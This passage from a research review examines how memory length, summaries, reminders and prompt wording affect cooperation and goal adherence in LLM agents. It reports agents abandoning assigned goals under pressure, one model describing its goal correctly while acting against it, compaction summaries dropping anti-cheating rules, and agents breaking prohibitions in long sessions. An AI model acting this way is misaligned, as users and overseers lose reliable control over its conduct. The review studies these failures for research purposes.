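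History length can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B leads Mistral-7B by 77.0 to 71.0 with a history of 3 rounds, but trails by 4.0 to 50.3 with a history of 80. Cutting the history from 80 rounds to 3 therefore raises GPT-OSS-120B by 73 points and Mistral-7B by 21, and this unequal effect biases a comparison made in a single harness. GPT-OSS-120B leads only at lengths 2 and 3, and its lead at length 2 is half a point.

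Cooperation can rise or fall sharply when the visible history grows by a single round. With no history, most models defect almost always in the public goods and trust games, as theory predicts. In the trust game, one visible round raises Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation from 0.2 to 100 percent, and a second halves it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rises from 0.4 percent with one visible round to 99.2 percent with two. Its average payoff with one visible round was almost exactly 4 points per round, so the two copies were probably claiming 4 each time. If so, the definition of cooperation gave a stable and fairly profitable agreement a score near zero. Liu and colleagues start their main plot at two visible rounds, which leaves these jumps out.

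Three repeats are few for results this unstable. With a history window of 40 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 percent cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma with a standard deviation of 46.6, which is roughly what one run of full cooperation and two collapsed runs would produce. Every run also limited the history the agents could see. By round 500, even the longest window, 80 rounds, hides the first 419. The full log consists of short lines and would probably fit in the context window of most of these models, but it was not tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation would keep falling if the agents saw all of it.

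In the benchmark *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared mechanisms that might sustain cooperation between models. When the mechanism was simply repeating the game, the number of past rounds agents could see made little difference. They note that Fontana and colleagues had found the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The memory-curse data are partly consistent with this, since five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in that game at every history length from 1 to 80. The results differ for the other games, perhaps partly because the two papers tested different models. *CoopEval* includes Google's Gemini models, while the memory-curse experiment used only open ones. The papers share two authors.

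### Unequal memory, invented records and silent agents

When both players are copies with the same history window, a low score doesn't show whether an agent defects because its own long record makes it defensive or because its partner's does. Liu and colleagues separated these two causes by pairing an agent that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80.

In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 45.2 percent of the time when both copies saw 2 rounds of history. When one copy saw 80 rounds and the other still saw 2, the first cooperated 4.2 percent of the time and the second 32.3 percent. The longer history therefore reduced cooperation most in the agent that read it, but also reduced its partner's. In all five models tested, the copy with the longer history cooperated less than its partner, with gaps ranging from 10 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 28 for Llama-4-Scout.

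Results from the three-player public goods game are less consistent. A GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw 2 rounds of history cooperated 37.7 percent of the time, while its two partners, which saw 80 rounds, cooperated 5.0 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single agent with a long memory makes the others cooperate less, but Llama-4-Scout groups with one or two long-memory members cooperated 88.7 and 90.1 percent of the time, respectively. Groups in which every member saw 2 rounds cooperated 82.6 percent of the time, and groups in which every member saw 80 rounds cooperated 45.8 percent of the time.

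The mixed-memory experiment also accidentally repeated a condition from the main experiment, GPT-OSS-20B with 80 rounds in the public goods game. The model cooperated 5.2 percent of the time in the main experiment (standard deviation 0.4) and 21.2 percent in the mixed-memory experiment (standard deviation 22.3). A small spread among three runs evidently did not guarantee that the next three would give similar results.

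The most informative follow-up holds the length of the record fixed and changes its content. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game, but only the most recent few were real. The harness replaced the others with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated and earned 10 points each. If long prompts by themselves made the models defensive, this would change nothing. The table compares the result with the two ordinary conditions from the main experiment, again in percent:

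| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds and nothing else | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

Cooperation rose in every model, so the content of the record matters and its length alone can't explain the decline. The effect fades as the record includes more real history. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 11.6 percent of the time.

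Liu and colleagues describe this as restoring cooperation, which fits only part of the result. Deleting the old rounds (middle column) also removes every old defection, and it brings Llama-3.3-70B to 50.8 percent. The invented rounds bring it to 97.4 percent, so almost half of the final score comes from a fictional partner who never defected. The experiment shows that the model cooperates with a partner who appears always to have cooperated, but not how it treats its actual partner.

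A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the view that the content of the history affects cooperation. The harness drew the invented rounds from the models' real choices and pushed each claim to an extreme, so the record mixed full cooperation with full defection. With 2 real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 percent of the time after a purely cooperative invented record and 3.1 percent after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated at or near 100 percent of the time after either record, as they also do in this game with 80 real rounds.

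Word counts from the agents' written reasoning hint at what happens when they read a bad record. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "risk" and "betray" stayed about equally common as histories grew, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, falling by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B between history lengths 2 and 80. At length 80, forward-looking terms made up 50.4 percent of the matched words in the immune pairings and 34.0 percent in the cursed ones.

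Word counts of this kind partly measure the outcome they are supposed to explain. An agent that has decided to cooperate is likely to write "maintain cooperation", which is on the forward-looking list. The opposite list contains "consistently", which one quoted agent used approvingly of a partner who had always made the highest claim.

To test the role of reasoning directly, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only a move. At a history length of 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in the trust game 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100 percent when it didn't. This is the largest gap in a table that includes, for each model, only the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. Across all 28 pairings of model and game at that length, agents cooperated more without written reasoning in 17, equally in 7 and less in 4. In one of those 4, Gemma-3-12B contributed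 in the public goods game 53.0 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

These results show how the same weights behave under a different instruction, so they reveal a disposition, though it may not be a strategic one. Without reasoning, many pairings have cooperation rates at or near 0 or 100 percent across most history lengths, possibly because the model just repeats whatever move is already in the record.

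The figures without reasoning at a length of 3 also look odd. Gemma-3-12B contributes 0.0 percent of the time at lengths 2 and 5 but 79.2 percent at length 3, close to its 71.0 percent with reasoning. Five other pairings also jump at length 3, each to within about ten points of its score with reasoning. Runs that used the reasoning prompt by mistake would produce this pattern. The paper gives no explanation, so comparisons are safer without those entries.

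In the last follow-up, Liu and colleagues changed the model itself. They took Mistral-7B, which had declined in all four games, and trained a small set of additional weights on reasoning texts from the public goods game, leaving the original weights untouched. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12,000 such texts for how far they looked ahead and how coherent they were, and 1,843 remained after further filters. The researchers didn't select texts by the move the agent made, but 98 percent of the forward-looking texts ended in cooperation.

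At a history length of 80, the training raised cooperation from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in the public goods game, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game, from 85.3 to 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the Traveler's Dilemma. Only the public goods game was in the training data. The model is unlikely to have merely learned to output the label A0, because it also cooperated more in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperating means choosing A3. The gain in cooperation was less reliable in that game, where 12 to 25 percent of runs at some history lengths still collapsed to low claims. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming changed by less than three points.

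The training gave Mistral-7B a new disposition, so the trained model's 99.9 percent cooperation rate isn't evidence that the original was cooperative underneath. It is also unclear whether the training taught foresight or only cooperativeness, because nearly every example contained both. Training on examples of cooperation without foresight would help to separate them. So would testing the model against a partner that always defects, since an agent that reasons about the future should stop cooperating with it after a while. In the reported tests, the trained model played only against copies of itself.

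### Students who saw up to four encounters

Liu and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on people, which they say showed that "an excessively long memory actually degrades cooperation". The original claim is more modest. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students at Beijing Normal University play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the table in the first section. The students sat in groups of eight, and a computer paired each one with a new, anonymous partner from the group every round. The screen showed what the two of them had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 encounters. Because partners were anonymous, students could not rely on their own memory of who had done what, so the screen determined how much of that history they could use.

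When students saw no history, cooperation fell from about half of all decisions to about a tenth. When they saw some history, it fell at first, then recovered and ended above half in every condition. Over the last 70 rounds analyzed, cooperation was highest, at about 60 percent, among students who saw two encounters. Ma and colleagues report that this rate was significantly higher than the rates at history lengths 0 and 4, but do not report that it was significantly higher than those at 1 and 3.

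Their explanation has two parts, which they combine in a formula. Most students were conditional cooperators, who tend to cooperate with partners who have cooperated with them. If such a student sees L encounters, n of them cooperative on the partner's side, the model gives the probability of cooperating as

(n / L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L), with α = 0.0969 and σ = 0.3001

The factor on the right grows with L, because people are less likely to defect after a longer unbroken record of cooperation. The factor on the left shrinks with L whenever the record contains a defection. For a partner who always cooperated, the probability is 91 percent at a length of 2 and 99 percent at a length of 4. For a partner who cooperated half the time, it is 80 percent at a length of 2 and 76 percent at 4. Longer records therefore help when the partner has always cooperated and hurt when the partner has often defected.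 The researchers fitted α and σ to their own data, so the close match between formula and experiment is weaker support than a correct prediction of new data would be.

In several of the language models, cooperation similarly jumps once a little history appears and declines later. Pairs with a clean record hold steady, while pairs with a damaged one get worse. The human result makes the memory curse less surprising but doesn't explain it. The human experiment stops at a history length of 4, where most of the models have barely begun to decline, if at all, and its students lost far less than the 71.5 points that GPT-OSS-20B lost between lengths 2 and 80. The students also changed partners every round, whereas the models played the same opponent 500 times.

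### From truncation to summary

Truncation drops the oldest rounds whatever happened in them. A summary has an author, even if the author is a program, and the author decides what to keep and how to put it. Suppose Player 2 defected in 6 of the first 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and both players have cooperated in the 60 rounds since. All three of these summaries are accurate:

- "Player 2 defected in 6 of 80 rounds."
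- "After a rough start, the players built a stable partnership."
- "Player 2 has exploited cooperation several times."

A count gives the number of defections but not their order, so the reader can't tell old defections from recent ones. The line about a partnership keeps the order but omits who was at fault. The line about exploitation assigns blame but omits the 60 good rounds. A history limited to the last 10 rounds would have included none of the defections and no judgment about them.

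Models already write such verdicts when they reason over long records. In the trust game, with 80 rounds in view, Gemma-3-12B observed at round 256 that its partner "continues to consistently choose A1" and decided to go on defecting. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, given an equally long record of a public goods game with some defections, concluded that the players mostly contributed, and it went on contributing. These agents could still reread the record in the next round and reach another conclusion. After a forced summary, an agent keeps the verdict but can no longer check it against the original record. The same applies to agents that write their own records, as the inhabitants of *Emergence World* do in their diaries.

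No published experiment seems to have given agents the same social dilemma with a raw record and with a summary of it, so the effect of summaries on cooperation is unknown. Liu and colleagues mention strategic summarization as a subject for future work. Their invented records come closest, since 78 invented rounds of mutual cooperation followed by 2 real rounds resemble a flattering summary followed by the most recent turns. If that comparison holds, a summary that glosses over old defections could raise a cooperation rate by 80 points or more, as the invented record did for Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game. But the invented rounds were false and had the same format as real ones, and a prose summary might influence a model less than a list of moves.

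*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies how the prompt describes past play in a game where identical agents repeatedly choose routes through a network, and a route gets worse as more agents take it. The changes include whose past choices the prompt lists and whether it gives an agent its payoffs or its regret, meaning how much better it could have done. The paper examines how agents learn and how much regret they build up. It doesn't measure cooperation rates, but its design would carry over easily to studies that do.

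To test summarization in a social dilemma, one would save a run at a round where the record contains both cooperation and defection, then continue copies of it under four conditions. All four would keep the same recent rounds, while the older rounds would be left in full, replaced by a count of moves, replaced by a summary from the agent's own model, or deleted. Comparing either summary with deletion would show the effect of the summary text, and comparing the count with the model's summary would show how much the wording adds. One would need several summaries of the same record, because a model may blame the partner in one summary and not in another.

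### Rules that summaries lose

There is more evidence on whether summaries preserve instructions. Developers call the forced summary of an agent's history compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports how compaction affects programming agents. For models with a context window of a million tokens, the researchers forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the agents' task scores barely changed. But the summaries dropped some of the rules the agents were given on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Its task came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the reference program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The first summary dropped about one of the three, and more disappeared with later compactions. Models differed a lot in how many rules they lost.

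In recordings of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what not to touch far more often than they dropped descriptions of what to build. One reason is that an agent can reread its program files from disk, while a rule that a user stated once exists only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would not detect this loss.

If summaries favor goals over restrictions in cooperation studies too, an agent in the fishery would remember "your goal is the largest total catch" after a compaction but forget "never leave fewer than 50 tons," and its cooperation rate would fall. The restriction is safe if it is in the system prompt and the harness doesn't change that prompt. Promises between agents are more likely to be lost, because they are made during play and exist only in the history. Nobody has tested this prediction in a game. It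 is based on results from programming tasks, where nobody else loses when the agent forgets a rule.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies such restrictions, which it calls side constraints. These are user instructions that govern how a task should proceed and remain valid in later turns. In the paper's opening example, an agent is working through a mailbox, and the summary drops the user's constraint and describes the job instead as deleting promotional and spam emails. The researchers inserted constraints into ordinary conversations, conversations with tool use and long research tasks, with 750 cases for each form of compaction. They checked whether each constraint survived the summary and whether the agent then obeyed it. Both checks matter for a study of cooperation, since an agent may break a rule that its summary still contains. The researchers propose extracting constraints and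 storing them separately from the summary.

An agent may break a rule because compaction deleted it from the context, or because of context rot, even though the rule is still there. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the two and cites work by Gamage, who found that agents increasingly broke prohibitions as conversations grew longer and attributed this to diluted attention. A log of the agent's actions looks the same in both cases, but the saved context shows whether the rule was present. The distinction also matters when comparing long runs with compacted ones, because compaction can delete some rules while strengthening those it keeps by removing the text around them.

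### Summaries of summaries

In a long run, the harness summarizes repeatedly, usually starting from the previous summary, so distortions can accumulate even when no single step contains an obvious lie. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. The first rewrite changes this to liking spicy food and the second to loving very spicy food, and the assistant ends up recommending wings with ghost pepper. In the fishery, "B took 35 tons once, in round 60" could become "B has overfished" and then "B tends to overfish", although B has behaved perfectly for 90 rounds.

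The proposed remedy, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), keeps two stores. The agent works from a memory it can rewrite, while a log that nobody can edit holds the original observations. The system periodically corrects the working memory against the log. It also stores new entries only if they don't contradict a set of protected facts.

Lam and colleagues support the design with a short derivation. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries may be as large as T × ε. If the system returns to the log every N summaries, the error can build up over only N of them and stays below about N × ε, plus any small error the correction leaves. In a run of 20 summaries with a correction after every fifth, the limit falls from 20ε to about 5ε.

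That result depends on the assumptions that errors have a fixed maximum and that the correction works, and a real system could fail on either point. Lam and colleagues did not build or test such a system. They present SSGM as a set of design principles and list the bounded error as a hypothesis for others to test in tasks of more than 100 turns. Their definition of error could also miss what matters in a game. They measure how far the meaning of the memory has moved from the truth by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. "B overfished once" and "B overfished often" may have very similar representations, but a fisher has good reason to treat them differently.

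In a repeated game, an experimenter can avoid summaries of summaries by having the harness write each new summary from the complete log of moves, which it records anyway. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents don't normally work this way because the system would have to process the full history again at every step. That takes a lot of computation for a programming agent with a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but little for a game with 500 short lines of moves and points.

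## Experiments that repeat or strengthen the agents' instructions

Unlike truncation and summaries, which remove text from what an agent reads, instruction re-injection only adds text, so its effect on cooperation depends on what the harness adds, where and how often. Most experiments on reminders and stronger instructions involve a single agent with nobody to cooperate with. They measure how well the added text keeps the agent on its goal, which is only indirect evidence about cooperation. The main exception is the fishery experiment by Piatti and colleagues, where a prompt to reason differently about each catch changed how long the fish lasted.

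### Rules, goals and advice

A reminder can restate the rules of the situation, restate the assigned goal, or advise the agent how to act. In the two-player fishery, the harness might insert one of these lines:

| Content | Example | Asks for cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "After each round the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons." | No |
| Goal | "Your goal is the largest total catch over the long run." | No |
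| Advice | "A good fisher always leaves half the lake." | Yes |

Only the advice openly asks for restraint, but a reminder of the rules can also change which move is best for a selfish player. Let p be the chance of another round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where one defection ends cooperation for good. Always cooperating earns an expected 2/(1 − p) points, and defecting now earns an expected 3 + p/(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half.

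Suppose a selfish agent late in a run has lost track of this rule and guesses a 40 percent chance of another round. It expects 3.33 points from cooperating and 3.67 from defecting, so it defects. A reminder that the chance is really 99 percent makes the expected score from cooperating far higher again, so the agent should now cooperate. An accurate rule can also discourage cooperation. If Fisher A learns from the harness in round 200 that this is the last round, A has no selfish reason to leave any fish in the lake.

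Reminding agents of their goal works similarly. In the original fishery, five agents share the lake for twelve months. They can each take 10 tons a month, for a yearly total of 120 tons each, or each take 20 tons in the first month and leave nothing. Reminding an agent that the year's total counts favors restraint, as long as the others hold back too, while reminding it to catch as much as possible this month favors emptying the lake.

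Restating rules and goals does not guarantee cooperation, though. Every prompt in Liu and colleagues' memory-curse experiment contained both, and cooperation still often fell as histories grew. No condition omitted them, so the experiment can't show how the models would have played without them. No experiment seems to have compared all three kinds of reminder in one game yet.

### Stronger wording in a trading simulation

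In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put a single agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives a budget, news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it can look up each company's carbon emissions. The system prompt tells it either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions. The fast-growing stocks are all heavy emitters, so the agent can't do both.

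The researchers then put pressure on the agent for 30 steps. If its goal was to cut emissions, it read emails from pension funds complaining about poor returns and articles about rivals that had dropped their environmental rules. Employees also sent it unrelated technical questions. No message directly told the agent to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its goal. Then

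drift = φ(baseline) − φ(pressure), or 0 if this is negative

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 random seeds, which varied the messages.

Arike and colleagues tested two wordings of the system prompt. The weak one only states the goal. The strong one adds that this is the agent's "one and only goal", that the agent should spend its whole budget on it, and, for the profit goal, that it should do so "completely ignoring emissions". Under the weak wording, drift scores for the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. The strong wording lowered drift in every model for both goals, and every difference was statistically significant. Arike and colleagues plot the strong-wording scores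 as curves without listing the values, and describe the remaining drift as minimal.

The weak-wording scores may overstate the effect of the pressure. All the baseline runs used the strong wording, so a weak-wording score combines the effect of the pressure with that of a less explicit prompt. The score also counts chance deviations away from the goal but records those toward it as zero, so even an agent with no tendency to drift would average slightly above zero over 20 seeds.

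The wording changed how the models compared with one another. With the profit goal and the weak wording, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended above 0.9. From those scores alone, the smaller models would seem more faithful to their instructions. The strong wording also had a larger effect on the larger models, and unequal effects like this bias comparisons made in a single harness.

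This experiment didn't test repetition, because the strong wording was in the system prompt from the start and was not repeated during the run. Under both wordings, the harness repeated only that the agent should invest most of its budget. Besides emphasizing the goal, the strong wording told the agent how to treat the competing consideration. An equally strong prompt in the fishery might order A to maximize its catch and completely ignore B's, which would probably keep A on its goal and reduce its cooperation.

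Strong wording was much less effective when the agents had to change course. In a second setup, the agents had a system prompt with instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimize emissions. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, even though the instructions for both phases were strongly worded.

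To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance between the system prompt and the decision explains little of it. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these the agent had in its history, the more it drifted, apparently because it continued the pattern. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not significant.

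If that explanation is right, a reminder placed just before the decision solves only the smaller problem, the distance to the instruction. The many examples of the agent doing something else remain. Showing the agent good examples of its own behavior, as Rath's anchoring does, might then keep it closer to its instructions than restating the goal would.

### Newer models and a weaker model's history

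*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading task using ten seeds and models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It also added a line to the strong prompt telling the agent to keep its entire budget, including money already invested, in the stocks that best served its goal. The drift score describes the portfolio at each step, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. Under 30 steps of pressure against a profit goal, all the newer models stayed close to zero, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

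The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and let them continue it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. With extended reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

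All these models had the strongly worded goal in their system prompt throughout. That instruction was enough when the history was their own and mostly free of lapses, but often not when it recorded someone else's lapses. In an emergency-room version, where the agent sorts patients by insurance status, most models recovered much better, so the effect depends on the task. The same problem should appear in a cooperation study after a period of overfishing, whichever agent caused it.

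The extra line in the prompt also affected some models more than others. When the researchers removed it and repeated the takeover, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal, which it had followed consistently with the line. The other models did about as well or slightly worse without it, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drifted marginally less.

### Reminders at intervals

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested repetition using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. One language model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and another plays the service agent. The researchers studied the customer model and restated its goal at turns 4 and 7.

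They measured drift by comparing the model with a reference, GPT-4.1, that saw the same conversation and the customer's original goal. At each turn, both models assign probabilities to the possible next words. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Another model, o1, also rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply matched the customer's profile and goal. These are the averages over all turns:

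| Model | Divergence, no reminder | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminder | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent and the ratings rose by 16 to 27 percent. For most models, divergence dropped immediately after a reminder, but in some cases it rose again in later turns. Dongre and colleagues also mention reductions of up to 30 percent, but these come from a separate table whose starting values for the same models are less than a tenth as large, so the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile.

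In the conversations without reminders, divergence stayed within a narrow band from the early turns to the late ones, and the ratings held steady or improved slightly. The customers were not gradually drifting from their goal, yet reminders still changed what they said. In a social dilemma, a reminder might likewise raise or lower the cooperation rate of an agent that had not drifted.

Dongre and colleagues explain the stable divergence as an equilibrium, a level to which the model returns after random disturbances, and argue that reminders lower it. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

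D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

D(t) is the divergence at turn t. The change is zero at D = −a/b, which is the paper's estimate of the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, this estimate falls from 20.4 without reminders to 17.6 with them, but for the 70B version it rises from 14.8 to 15.7, contrary to the paper's description of a consistent downward shift.

The fitted slopes support the theory less than they seem to. A negative b is supposed to indicate a force that pulls the model back toward its goal. For the 70B model, b is about −1 in both conditions, so the divergence at one turn is unrelated to the divergence at the next. Random variation around a constant average would give the same slope. For the 8B model with reminders, b is −2.44. A divergence one point above the equilibrium of 17.6 would then be followed by one 1.44 points below it, and the deviations would keep growing, so the divergence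 would not settle at 17.6. The measured drop in the table doesn't depend on this theory, but the theory can't be used to predict how long a reminder's effect lasts.

A single instruction fades faster with some models and instructions than with others. In *DIAL* (2026), researchers asked models to work a given concept into their answers during a ten-turn conversation. When the request appeared only in the first turn, two methods that relied on that text scored 0.14 and 0.20 for the concept by turn ten, about the same as the 0.16 scored by a model that received no request. By contrast, the newer models in the trading simulation followed their system prompt for 30 steps without the prompt being repeated.

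Developers of working agents have found that more frequent reminders are not always better. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that stop too early or give up on errors because, late in a session, they no longer attend to instructions that are still in the system prompt. Its developers insert short reminders when this happens. They decided against repeating the whole system prompt every few turns because that fills the context with instructions the agent doesn't currently need, and they found that the model ignores a reminder that appears at every step. Some long simulations go further and present the rules through three channels, as *Emergence World* does.

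The developers also report that models complied noticeably more often when reminders arrived as user messages than as further system messages. The effect of this placement probably varies by model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, the system prompt gave the profit goal and the user message that followed gave the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. If a reminder in a user message departs even slightly from the system prompt, for example by adding a hint of restraint, some models may treat it as a new instruction and others may disregard it. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by copying the system prompt word for word into the reminder.

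### The fishery and universalization

Piatti and colleagues' simulation platform, GovSim, includes the fishery, a pasture that shepherds share, and a river that factories pollute, all with the same underlying arithmetic. In each run, five copies of one model share the resource, and the run succeeds if the resource lasts twelve months. The researchers wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed. They ran each model five times in each scenario.

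Eight of the 13 models in the main results never succeeded. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Four models, including Llama-3-70B, used up the resource in the first month of every run. Their agents collected an average of 20 units each, a sixth of the 120 they could have collected over the year.

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed because they did not work out the long-term consequences of their catches. They therefore prompted the agents to use universalization, a form of moral reasoning that judges an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. For example, an agent in the fishery might reason, "If all five of us take 15 tons, 25 remain, and the lake recovers to only 50." The prompt made the resource last significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025),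 which reruns the simulation, gives the same rationale for the prompt.

Universalization falls between a reminder of the rules and advice. The line about 25 remaining tons adds no new fact, because an agent could work it out from rules it already has. But asking what happens if everyone does the same directs the agent's attention to the group, and few agents would read it as encouragement to overfish. An agent that empties the lake in the first month has not run long enough to lose its goal. If universalization helps such an agent, it does so by supplying reasoning the agent did not produce on its own, rather than by correcting drift.

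In another GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of successful runs fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. In at least one run, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then less after talking with the others. The newcomer had also missed the first three months, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its selfish goal from the effect of its missing history.

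Before each decision in GovSim, agents also read what the others said after the last harvest. These discussions were mostly negotiation, and they reduced overuse by 21 percent. A harness that repeats instructions in such a simulation adds to reminders the agents already give one another, so its measured effect may be smaller than it would be among agents that don't communicate.

All these results come from models released by 2024, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Researchers have since used GovSim with newer models, but often while testing another change as well. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to study how the relations between agents affect their decisions. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so that a more capable model could not lead or exploit the others.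 Success rates from such runs depend on both the model and the relations the researchers assigned, so comparing them with the 2024 figures would not isolate the effect of using a newer model.

### Restoring a goal or supplying the behavior

If a reminder raises an agent's cooperation rate, the agent may already have been disposed to cooperate but stopped following its goal, and the reminder restored that goal. We have good reason to expect this because some coding agents overlook instructions in their own system prompts.

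Alternatively, the reminder may create cooperation instead of restoring what was lost to drift. The simulated customers in τ-bench changed their replies after a reminder although they had not been drifting, and GovSim's agents overfished before they had time to drift. Newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps of the trading simulation, so a reminder has almost nothing to restore in runs of that length. If it still changed their cooperation, the likely cause would be the text of the reminder. Runs of several hundred steps may well be different.

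An agent can also remember a goal without acting on it. At the end of one run, Arike and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what goal it was following. It correctly described both phases of its instructions, including the switch to low emissions, but then said it was choosing investments "based solely on growth potential and financial returns". A reminder would have given this agent no new information, although the added emphasis might still have changed its behavior.

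One way to separate the two explanations is to remind some agents of a competitive goal. Half the runs give Fisher A the usual goal, the largest total catch over the long run. The other half tell it to finish with a larger total catch than Fisher B. In both, the reminder repeats the system prompt's goal word for word. For a competitive fisher, restraint has little value, because a lake that stays full helps B as much as A. In an invented example, the cooperation rates might be:

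| Assigned goal | No reminder | Reminder restores the goal | Reminder adds cooperativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest long-run catch | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Larger catch than B | 45% | 20% | 65% |

The runs with the usual goal can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict 80 percent. With the competitive goal, a reminder should lower cooperation if it restores the goal, and raise cooperation if it makes the model more careful or considerate. No change in either group would suggest that the agents were already following their goals or that they ignored the reminder.

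The result could still mislead if models hold to some goals more firmly than to others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* reports that GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke rules in their system prompt more often when those rules conflicted with values such as security and privacy. A model trained to be considerate might similarly resist a competitive goal, and a reminder would then have little effect even if reminders generally restore goals. To check for this, the researcher can measure how competitively the model plays in the first few rounds, just after it reads the goal. If it already cooperates in most of them, it never adopted the goal, and the competitive runs can't answer the question for that model.

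A second experiment gives some agents the long-run goal in the system prompt and the competitive goal in the reminder, and gives others the reverse. If an agent's cooperation follows the reminder regardless of the system prompt, the harness is setting the goal, and the score is weak evidence of how the model treats its original instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash might well behave this way, since it readily followed the user's conflicting goal in the trading simulation.

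The earlier check for confusion, asking a copy of the agent to state its goal, is also useful just before each reminder. If reminders change cooperation just as much in agents whose copies answered correctly, lost information doesn't explain the change. The question has to go to a copy because answering it can remind the agent of its goal. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its goal at the end of one run, it stated the goal and then identified high-emission stocks in its portfolio that it should already have sold.

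## Experiments that steer the model's activations

Several teams have steered models' activations toward traits like altruism or agreeableness to change how the models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Activation capping, by contrast, is meant to keep a model in its usual character. Nobody seems to have tested it in a social dilemma, so the evidence on whether it also changes cooperation is indirect.

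### Finding the direction of a trait

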